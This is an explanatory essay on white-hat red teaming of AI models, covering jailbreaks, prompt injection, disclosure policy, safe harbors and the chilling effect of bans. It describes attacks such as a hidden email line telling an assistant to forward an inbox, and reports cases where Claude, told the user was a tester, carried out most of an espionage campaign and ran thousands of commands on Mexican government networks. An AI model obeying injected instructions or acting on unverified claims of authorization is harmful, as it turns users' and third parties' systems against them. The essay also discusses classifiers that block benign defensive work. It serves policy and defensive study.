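# White-hat testing of AI systems: designing the roles and protecting good-faith researchers

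## What white-hat testing of an AI system is

White-hat testing of an AI system means attacking it to find and report its flaws, without intending harm. The name comes from computer security, where a "white hat" is a hacker who looks for weaknesses so that the owner can repair them. Most attacks on AI systems are written. The tester types requests into a chatbot, or sends them to the underlying model through its programming interface, looking for ones that produce something the company has tried to prevent.

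The wider term is red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. In American military simulations of the Cold War, the enemy side was red and the home side blue. According to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, security professionals borrowed the terms for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed them from security. The meaning changed along the way. A security red team attacks a network much as a real intruder would. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), with tasks ranging from making a model assert a wrong answer in mathematics to making it reveal a fake credit card number. CSET objected that this was closer to stress testing than to a staged attack, and that such a narrow view leaves out the theft of a model or the poisoning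 of its training data. The objection is fair, but the definitions now in use are broad enough to address it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a glossary and taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define AI red teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, for flaws, unwanted behaviour and risks of misuse. This definition covers harmful outputs as well as security faults.

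A less noticed change in the meaning of "red team" is that it no longer always implies permission. In security, a red team is authorized by definition. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for outsiders who test released AI systems, with or without the company's explicit consent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still describes the typical case as a controlled exercise in which the developer collaborates. Both kinds of work exist, but a tester who simply opened an account, unlike one the developer invited, has not explained who she is.

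### What the tester attacks

Every large AI company publishes a usage policy, a list of permitted and prohibited uses. A policy might forbid using the model to write malicious software. Longpre and colleagues explain that breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, which let the company close the user's account or go to court.

Companies enforce their policies with safeguards, measures that keep a model from giving prohibited help. Some are built into the model through training, which teaches it to refuse requests such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Others operate outside the model. The most important of these is the classifier, a separate AI model that screens prompts or answers for misuse. A classifier might detect that a conversation has turned to weapon-making and cut off the answer before the user sees it.

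A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. For example, a reworded request might get the model to write a fraudulent letter it had just refused to write. Many jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), applicants had to find one prompt that, starting from an empty conversation, got the model to answer all five biological safety questions without triggering the moderation system.

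Prompt injection works differently, because the person at the keyboard may be its victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and these make it act against its user or operator. Suppose that an assistant summarizes someone's email, and one message contains a concealed line telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the injection has succeeded. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use the shorter term more broadly.)

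### One job, from both sides

A tester might work on a chatbot whose usage policy forbids help with bank fraud. She chooses one behaviour to test and writes down that the safeguard fails if the model produces a usable message impersonating a bank. This takes some knowledge of the subject, since a person who can't tell a workable fraud from a clumsy one can't tell whether the safeguard failed. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organizations, likewise finds that manual testing needs expertise in the field and a deep understanding of how to probe a model.

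Then she tries prompts, often a great many, and changes the wording after each refusal. She records the exact prompt, the answer, the date, the model version and any settings. When a prompt works, she runs it again several times in a fresh conversation, because one success may be luck. She also wants to know which safeguard failed, but this is hard to establish from outside. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a closed system withholds an answer, a researcher often cannot tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model declined or the interface cut the response short.

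The researcher then reports what she found. If the company has a disclosure policy, it sets out publicly what outsiders may test, how to report flaws and when they may publish. She has to read its scope carefully. For example, one of OpenAI's disclosure documents, on giving flaws public catalogue numbers, covers technical faults that threaten the company's systems or data and leaves jailbreaks to other channels. The company may also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports, but bounties also restrict what they cover. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only make the model respond rudely or give facts that any search engine would find.

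However the tester reports a problem, the company has to be able to repeat what she did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute recommend that programmes make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. After the company makes a fix, she tests the original prompt again and then similar ones, in case the fix blocked only the original wording.

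The company's records of the same afternoon show an account that asked for something forbidden in forty different wordings, got it on the forty-first attempt, and then asked for it five more times. A fraudster looking for a working prompt would leave similar records. Her careful repetition makes the finding worth reporting, but it also makes her account look more suspicious.

The two people differ in what they want and in what they do next. The fraudster sends the message to victims, while the tester sends it to the company. Neither difference can be seen in a single prompt. The text doesn't reveal intent, because an attacker can also type "I am a security researcher". Conduct comes after the prompt, and much of it happens where the company cannot see. Anthropic, writing in 2026 about security work done with its model Claude Fable 5, similarly concluded that the legitimate case differs from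 the harmful one in who does the work and with what authority.

A longer record helps somewhat. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them from a larger group because it had enough detail on each to match the user's methods to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. So an account's history can reveal a good deal about someone running an actual operation, but it reveals less about our tester, whose history before she reports consists of attempts and one success.

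### Good faith

Since the prompt cannot settle the matter, the usual test is good faith, and AI researchers have borrowed their wording for it from American criminal law. In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. The policy does not affect civil claims, as a commentary on Mondaq notes. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. She must also use what she learns mainly to make that kind of device or service, or the people who use it, safer or more secure. The department says that a person who looks for flaws to extort the owners is not acting in good faith, even if he calls it research.

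The definition is a little circular, since it explains good-faith research as access for good-faith testing. Whether research qualifies therefore depends mostly on the other conditions, which are how the test is done and how the results are used, and nobody can check how the results are used until after the test.

Longpre and colleagues adopted this wording and widened it to cover attempts to bring out any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally disallows. They call this wider category "safety research". It includes both a tester who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's messages and one who gets it to write hate speech. The original text clearly covers the first tester, who is investigating a security flaw, but it may not cover the second, because nobody's security has failed.

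Extending white-hat testing from computer security to AI creates a new difficulty. A security researcher avoids harm largely by leaving other people's data and machines alone, but a person testing a model for harmful outputs has to produce them to show that the model will. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that knowingly generating some kinds of content, especially images and video, can be illegal in certain jurisdictions whatever the purpose. The duties they list for researchers reduce this problem but don't remove it. Researchers are to test only systems that are in scope, report promptly, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they are to stop, report it and delete the copies. These duties all concern the researcher's conduct, which Longpre and colleagues propose judging after the event.

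### How it differs from testing software

In ordinary software, the same input usually causes the same crash. Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt and then answer the same prompt a minute later. A finding is therefore often a rate, such as three successes in twenty tries, and a run of refusals doesn't prove that the model will always refuse. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may miss what somebody with more time, resources or luck would find. They add that later training or new attacks can change the result. Companies also update and retire models, sometimes during a study, which is why Longpre and colleagues list lasting access to an unchanging version among researchers' needs.

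Flaws in an AI model are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software, where a programmer can often point to the faulty line. A model's behaviour comes from data rather than a programmer's logic, and according to another CSET publication, its flaws are often hard to pin down, though they can be easy to exploit. The company can train the model further or adjust a classifier, but either step may block some prompts and miss others.

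Companies and researchers disagree about how far such repairs reach. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reject this, arguing that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for developers before release. Yet they also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, which suggests that closing one class leaves many others. Anthropic allows for jailbreaks that have no near-term remedy because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model. The two positions are compatible if "fixed" means only that the reported prompt and close variants of it no longer work.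 A programme would do well to promise testers no more than that.

Testing most leading AI models also requires an account, because the models run only on the company's own computers. A researcher who wants to test a router, by contrast, can buy one and pull it apart. Longpre and colleagues compare AI models with search engines, which anyone can use without an account, and with social media posts, many of which are public. AI companies have more control over outside scrutiny than search or social media companies do. If an AI company closes a researcher's account, the test ends, along with any other research that depended on the same access. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are the exception, since researchers can run them on their own machines. That was one reason so much red teaming in 2024 used Meta's Llama 2.

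### Testing a model and testing with a model

Other researchers use a model as a tool to look for flaws in someone else's software, such as a browser or a payment system, instead of testing the model itself. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lists AI-powered analysis among the ways the company finds flaws in other organizations' software.

Safeguards block both groups, for partly different reasons. Someone testing the model asks for prohibited material on purpose, so a safeguard that stops her is working as intended. Someone testing software has no interest in the safeguards, but they block her because her requests resemble an attacker's. Anthropic classes penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and bug bounty work as "high-risk dual use". Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all three until the company can better limit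 access to people it knows to be legitimate.

The two groups also need different arrangements. Model testers need the safeguards left on, because they are testing them, and accounts that won't be banned for the attempt. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, for example, gives accepted participants free access to a version of the model with the current classifiers in place, for authorized red teaming only. Software testers need the safeguards relaxed, so a company that offers only one of these arrangements won't meet the other group's needs.

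A case in June 2026 involved both a possible safeguard failure in an AI model and vulnerabilities in other software. According to CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken Fable 5. The evidence was a set of software vulnerabilities that the model had identified and, in one instance, code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had to examine these findings to judge whether the model's safeguard had failed meaningfully. It gave the same task to other models, found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the behaviour was a borderline case for Fable 5's safeguards. CNAS still described the severity as contested.

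## Why AI companies block people who attack their models

### Attackers who claim to be testers

The best reason a company has for blocking testers is that spies and criminals also claim to be testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity detected in mid-September 2025. According to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a Chinese state-sponsored group had posed to Claude, Anthropic's model, as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

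An unknown hacker who broke into Mexican government systems used a similar story, claiming to be pursuing a bug bounty, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). According to the account Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

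These cases support a broader argument for closing accounts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that probably no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company therefore tries to make serious jailbreaks hard to find, and monitors its users closely to stop the jailbreaks that succeed. An attacker usually needs many attempts. If the company closes his account after twenty, he has to start over with a new email address and credit card. An exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would let him keep trying from the same account.

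Wrongly blocking a researcher is also easier to undo than letting an attacker through, because the company can restore an account the next day but can't take back instructions for a nerve agent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want companies to be more open to testers, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

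The same reasoning leads companies to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are likely benign, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports the company's figure that the safeguards activate in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average includes people who want a recipe or a cover letter, so the share is presumably far higher for someone who works on software security all day.

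A company is right to give no weight to an unsupported claim typed into a chat. But both impostors got what they wanted from the model without any special exemption for researchers, so the cases mostly show that a model is a poor judge of who is talking to it. A company, however, can check a person's identity and employer outside the conversation.

Both impostors also pretended to be testing other people's networks, so their cases are most relevant to users who ask a company to relax its safeguards. A spy could instead claim to be testing the safeguards themselves, but he would gain more attempts to get past them, which the company can limit and monitor.

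Outsiders also helped expose the Mexican attack. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, came across the hacker's conversations with Claude while trying new ways to track hackers online. Anthropic investigated their claims and banned the accounts.

### Evidence for a future lawsuit

A report of a flaw is also evidence that the company knew about it. Suppose a fraudster robs people using a jailbreak that a researcher had reported to the company three months earlier. If the victims sue for negligence, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and they can use the report to show that it had known of the danger for three months.

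In 2024, legal scholars warned that fear of negligence suits can deter a developer from documenting the risks of its models, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave build on this warning and conclude that a company has a perverse incentive not to acknowledge a jailbreak report.

As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI models. They say OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and later walked back its support after a public backlash, while Anthropic lobbied against it from the start. An Anthropic spokesperson reportedly called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". If this account is right, OpenAI wanted less exposure to lawsuits, as most companies do, though Anthropic opposed the bill despite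 facing the same courts. It doesn't follow that OpenAI ignored any jailbreak report to avoid creating evidence.

Their other evidence is more relevant. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of the model's answers that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain the silence, but so could an understaffed safety team or a neglected inbox. He and Gleave claim only that it may reflect more than disorganization.

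Ignoring a report may not be good legal strategy. The researcher still has a copy of her email, and a court might judge the company more harshly if it ignored the warning than if it fixed the flaw. A cautious lawyer would more likely advise the company not to invite reports, or not to let outsiders look for flaws. Fear of liability therefore explains missing reporting channels and broad bans on testing better than it explains ignored reports. It is a poor justification for any of them, because the company would be protecting itself by making it harder for injured people to prove what happened.

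### Reputation

Companies advertise their safeguards, and a published jailbreak spoils the advertisement. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. A company that has made such a claim has something to lose when an outsider finds one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers, who grade the reports themselves, a reason to understate how serious a finding is. Gleave says that companies listen to his organization's findings but dispute their severity. (An organization that finds jailbreaks has its own reasons to rate them highly.)

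It is less clear that an ordinary jailbreak costs a company many sales. Researchers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a customer who leaves one company over a jailbreak has few safer alternatives.

The one good reason to keep a jailbreak secret is that publishing a working method before the company has fixed the flaw gives it to attackers. This risk justifies asking researchers to delay publication, but not stopping them from testing. Once the fix works, continued secrecy protects the company's reputation much more than anyone's safety.

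A company can also reduce the embarrassment by promising less. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5 probably could not resist every jailbreak, so it could later describe a narrow one as something it had expected. The same jailbreak would have been more embarrassing for a company that had called its model unbreakable.

### Copying and copyright

Testing can also look like theft through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a great many answers from a better one. A researcher who measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests may also use a script to send thousands of prompts and save every reply. Fable 5 has classifiers for distillation as well as for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

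The fear of distillation has some basis. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs the security firm Luta Security, criticizes strict safeguards. But she writes in the firm's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that Chinese models have advanced partly by distilling American ones. A company can reasonably limit how much output an unknown user may collect, and raise the limit for researchers it has checked. The fear hardly applies to someone who sends forty prompts in an afternoon.

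Copyright is different because accurate findings cause the company the most trouble. If a tester shows that an image generator reproduces frames from films, the studios can use her evidence in court. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is the main example from 2023 and 2024. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist who tested Midjourney's generator and found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon ran to hundreds of dollars, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made new accounts hard to open.

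According to the paper, the company also changed its terms of service to threaten suspension or legal action over such research. In the terms, Midjourney warns any user whose knowing infringement costs it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The wording is aimed at infringers, but it also covers researchers testing whether the generator copies films, because they have to knowingly ask it for a copy. The artist, Reid Southen, co-wrote the paper, so this account of the suspensions comes from one side, though the quoted terms are Midjourney's own.

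Other companies have defended themselves in similar ways. The licence for Meta's Llama 2 ends the access of anyone who uses the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's testing of the model amounted to hacking. Legal self-defence is the weakest reason for blocking testers, because banning a person who shows that a model copies protected work makes no user safer. A company may still defend itself in court and close the account of someone who sells copied pictures.

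### The work of reading reports

An employee at the company also has to read what testers send, repeat the test, find a specialist who can say whether the answer would really help an attacker, and compare the answer with what other tools already provide. To judge one report in June 2026, Anthropic repeated part of the work on at least eight other models.

Some reports waste reviewers' time. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a software developer who writes as defnull complains that AI tools asked to find flaws in sound software often invent the conditions under which a flaw would exist. Longpre and colleagues suspect that a shortage of staff is also one reason some researchers who apply to companies' access programmes never hear back.

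Limited staff time justifies requiring a standard form, answering slowly and rejecting reports without evidence, but not closing accounts. A banned tester can still write to the company, but she can no longer rerun her prompts to answer its questions. The large companies can also find staff when they consider the matter urgent. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams.

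### Governments, and the suspension of Fable 5

A finding can also bring in the government, as one did in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and the government did not object.

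Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also tested the safeguards, and its researchers wrote a report on the software flaws and the one exploit they had obtained from the model. On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials to share the report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, found it unclear why Amazon had tested the model and when it first contacted Anthropic. The government may have asked for the test. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that officials had sought Amazon's feedback on the model.

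On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a directive under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5.

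The two sides still disagree about whether the finding was serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated, and that the government would not have issued the directive if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access. According to a Semafor report relayed by Financial Express, officials also suspected that a group linked to China was already using the same method. It is unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said nobody at the White House had raised the matter with it.

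Anthropic replied that the researchers had found a few minor flaws, all already known, and that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the rule to everyone. Anthropic later compared the results with those of less capable models, which found the same flaws, and this supported its claim about the flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable 5.

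These are the company's own tests, but Moussouris had reached a similar view. Anthropic had privately shown her the Amazon paper, and in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she described the behaviour as ordinary defensive work and said no safeguard could block it without harming defenders. Anthropic picked her as a reviewer, but she has since sharply criticized its safeguards. Other security professionals wrote to ask the government to lift the controls. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, counted 54 signatures, and Kahn soon afterwards put the number at about 100. Most signatories had not seen the Amazon paper, so their letter is better evidence of how much they valued the model than of what Amazon had found.

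The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but admits that it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company had trained the classifier to block behaviour that it described in the same announcement as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Moussouris fears that other American developers will now also block too much, so that the government doesn't single them out.

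The suspension was expensive, though its total cost is hard to calculate. It left Anthropic without its newest product for nineteen days. The newsletter aicentral, in *Investor and Informant*, reports that shares in Zhipu, a Chinese competitor, closed 33 percent higher on the Monday after the shutdown. Zhipu had also just announced a new model, so the suspension may explain only part of the rise.

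### What companies could learn from it

One lesson is that an outsider's finding can shut down a product, and companies that learn this lesson will want fewer outsiders looking. The risk of a shutdown is greatest for developers of the most capable models. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

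The government's reaction is also hard to predict. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, criticized the administration for "ad hoc, transactional policymaking." If a company can't tell which finding will alarm the government, it has reason to fear all of them. The directive also gave companies a new reason to turn people away. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. Under an order like this one, a company would have to exclude every foreign tester, even those it knew well.

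Still, blocking testers would hardly have saved Fable 5. Customers could get the model through Amazon's cloud service, among other places, so Anthropic couldn't have banned Amazon as it might ban a student. The flaw would also have existed even if nobody had reported it.

The opposite lesson is that a company needs a trusted way to receive and answer reports, because people who find flaws will otherwise take them elsewhere. Anthropic acted on this lesson by opening a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, starting work on a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the new programme is so much more open than Anthropic's existing one for biological and chemical weapons because of government pressure.

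The Fable 5 case supports this lesson less than it first appears to. Anthropic had run an outside bug bounty before the launch, and Amazon surely knew whom to call at a company in which it had invested billions. The government's complaint, at least as its source put it, was about how Anthropic responded, not how the report arrived. Besides an inbox for reports, Anthropic needed a way to show outsiders, within hours, how serious the finding was and what it was doing about it. Anthropic's own diagnosis is similar. It said that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to treat as urgent, and that governments had none for when to step in.

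### Who pays for each mistake

A company that lets an attacker use its model risks lawsuits, bad headlines and now perhaps a government order, but it usually sees no loss when it blocks a researcher. Nobody at the company has to account for the flaws that the researcher might have reported. Those flaws remain, and much of the harm falls on people who are later defrauded or attacked by someone who has found them.

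Some invented numbers show how this can lead a sensible company to block too many people. Suppose 100 people ask to attack a model. Ninety-nine are honest, and one is a criminal who would cost the company $1,000 if it let him in. Each honest tester would save the company $5 and the public another $20. The company compares a gain of $495 with a loss of $1,000 and turns everyone away. But the honest testers would have saved the company and the public $2,475 in total, which is more than the criminal would have cost the company.

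The criminal also has victims. If they lose 1,000 on top of the company's loss, admitting all 100 people still produces a net gain of 475. If they lose 2,000, it produces a net loss. When a jailbreak could help someone make a nerve agent, the victims' losses may outweigh everything else, and a company that blocks first is doing what the public would want. When the worst outcome is an insulting poem or a copied image from a film, the same caution mostly protects the company.

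The company's calculation changes if it can tell testers from attackers more reliably. Suppose an identity check cuts the share of criminals among applicants from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. The company's expected loss from 100 applicants falls to 100, while the honest ones still save it about 500. It now gains by letting applicants in, even if it ignores the benefit to the public.

The asymmetry reverses when excluding a researcher harms the company. This can happen if a criminal uses the flaw she would have reported and the victims learn that the company turned her away. It can also happen if she can take her finding elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X, where the company learns of them at the same time as everyone else. Amazon had a more powerful option, since its chief executive could call the White House. A graduate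 student who found the same flaw would have had much less power to impose consequences on Anthropic for ignoring her.

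## Do bans and threats drive out good-faith research?

A researcher who expects a company to close her account or sue her may never start the project, or she may test another company's model or choose a less contentious question. She may do the work and keep the result to herself, or publish it without telling the company first, because warning the company would also reveal whom to ban. When fear keeps people from doing or publishing research, it is usually called a chilling effect.

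Some of these reactions do more harm than others. The public loses little if a student tests one chatbot instead of another with the same flaw. It loses more if she finds a dangerous flaw and tells nobody, or if she publishes a working jailbreak without first telling the company, because criminals then learn of it as soon as the company does. Researchers have counted some of these reactions in software security, but the evidence for AI is mostly testimony.

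### Seven companies in 2024

Much of that testimony comes from Longpre and 22 colleagues, who compared the published policies of seven companies in March 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All seven had a usage policy, and most of their terms of service prohibited the work behind many published jailbreak findings. Cohere's written policy was the most permissive. It allowed deliberate attacks on its model if the tester reported any prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the attack.

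OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also offered some form of legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's testing rules. But the promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone into another person's account. They usually didn't protect a tester who got a model to write hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the promise hard to rely on in a dispute.

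Banned researchers often had no clear way to appeal. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies, and only Google and Inflection gave users a real explanation when they enforced their policies. Midjourney, one of the three with an appeals process, suspended researchers more often than any of the other companies, so an appeals process alone doesn't offer much protection.

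The authors knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, which is understandable, but outsiders therefore can't check what the researchers typed or how many lost their accounts. The cases show that good-faith testers do get banned, but not how often.

Longpre and colleagues based their account of the effect on research on informal discussions among themselves and with their colleagues. They used no questionnaire and did not report how many people took part. They also warned that their sample leaves out people who had chosen not to do safety research, had no access to the companies' models or had stayed away for fear of legal liability. The sample therefore misses the people a chilling effect would deter most, which biases it toward understating the effect. The paper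 is also biased in the other direction, because it argues for stronger protection and one of its authors had repeatedly lost his own account.

After reading a draft of the paper in late January 2024, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors still found the scope unclear. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened bounties for certain jailbreaks, and Anthropic has added its public reporting programme for Fable 5. Researchers accepted into these programmes now have explicit permission for work that would probably have broken the rules in early 2024, but those who just open an account and start testing have gained much less. The paper's comparison is more than two years old, so it isn't a reliable guide to what any of the seven allows today.

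### Research that never starts

Research that nobody started leaves no record, so the only way to learn about it is to ask people what they gave up. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego did this for software security in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). They invited 1,369 people who had written to public mailing lists about software flaws to take part, and 110 gave usable answers.

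To avoid leading participants towards a complaint, the survey listed concern about legal challenges alongside four other reasons for deciding not to study a product. The others were that the product was unpopular, that the work might take too long, and that the researcher lacked data or lacked computing power. Participants used a slider to show how far they agreed that they had decided against studying a product for each reason. More than 38 percent agreed or strongly agreed that they had done so because of legal concerns, and strong agreement was about one and a half times as common as the average for the other reasons. But 40 of the 110 participants strongly disagreed, which suggests that legal risk strongly affects some researchers' decisions and hardly affects others'.

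When asked directly, about 49 percent of respondents said they had at some time feared legal action over their research. A little over half of those, or roughly one in four of the whole sample, said the fear had stopped or changed a project. Twenty-two percent had actually been threatened, and two people had been defendants in court.

These are the best figures available, but only 8 percent of the people invited ended up in the sample, and those who had run into legal trouble had more reason to respond. The mailing lists also miss anyone who left the field before posting to one. Oddly, a quarter of the participants who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had made them drop a target. Perhaps they avoided every risky product and so had no reason to be afraid, or perhaps some moved the slider carelessly.

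Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found a smaller piece of evidence by accident while recruiting for a second experiment. The experiment required security researchers to send polite emails asking makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to test a product. Two academics and one independent researcher showed interest but then withdrew. Two of them feared retaliation from companies they dealt with regularly, some of which also funded their projects.

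Four others did take part, and their results show why "just ask first" is poor advice. They approached 75 companies. Fifteen gave permission, 39 never answered, and the rest refused, let the conversation lapse or wanted a telephone call, which the experiment's rules didn't allow. Four of the companies that agreed wanted editorial control over the report. Excluding companies that wanted a call or might never have received the request, the two academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the two independent researchers from 2 of 20.

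Part of that gap may be because the academics happened to write to 15 companies that already had a disclosure policy, while the independents wrote to only 3. Companies with a policy seemed somewhat more willing to agree, although the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Still, a researcher without a university affiliation can't assume that anyone will reply.

The source of the fear applies to AI too, since a jailbreak tester's whole job is often to break a system's terms of service. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. All 36 had personal experience of legal risk, so the study can't show how common such trouble is, but it does show what they worried about. The researchers'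 own summary, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), reports that participants named contract law far more often than the anti-hacking statutes, because essential research may break the terms of service of the system under study.

The size of the effect in the 2017 survey doesn't carry over to AI testing, because the survey measured fear of legal action, and a lawsuit is expensive for the company too. An AI company can close an account in seconds without consulting a lawyer, so AI testers probably face a milder penalty more often. That penalty may still be severe for a doctoral student whose other experiments run on the same account. Longpre and colleagues add that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first person who tries something, and then copy her methods. If they are right, one suspension could discourage people who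 have never dealt with the company.

There is fairly good evidence that legal risk prevents some software research. The same effect is likely in AI research, but nobody has measured it.

### Research that moves elsewhere

In early 2024, most of the testing that Longpre and colleagues knew of focused on two model families, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's. Nobody can ban a researcher from running Llama on her own machine, so its popularity looks like the result of researchers avoiding bans.

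Bans may not be the reason researchers choose downloadable models. Longpre and colleagues also list technical reasons to prefer them. Researchers can see the probabilities behind each word, compare the finished model with the version that existed before safety training, and keep an unchanging copy indefinitely. Many people would choose Llama for these reasons even if no company had ever banned anyone. OpenAI's popularity also counts against the theory that bans drive researchers away, since OpenAI was one of the four companies known to have suspended researchers. People tested its models anyway because they were capable, widely used and easy to reach through a programming interface.

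The evidence that bans and threats affect which topics researchers choose is weaker. According to the same informal discussions, some researchers choose harmless prompt attacks over dangerous ones, or study text when images or a model's use of tools would matter more. If this is common, the areas where the harm could be worst would have the fewest testers. But a tester may avoid images because some are illegal to produce, regardless of what the company promises.

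In software, too, one participant in the survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues avoided products from companies that threaten researchers, and others said they assessed the legal danger before choosing a target. A company that threatens researchers may therefore receive fewer reports of its flaws than a rival that doesn't, and may take this as a sign that its security is better.

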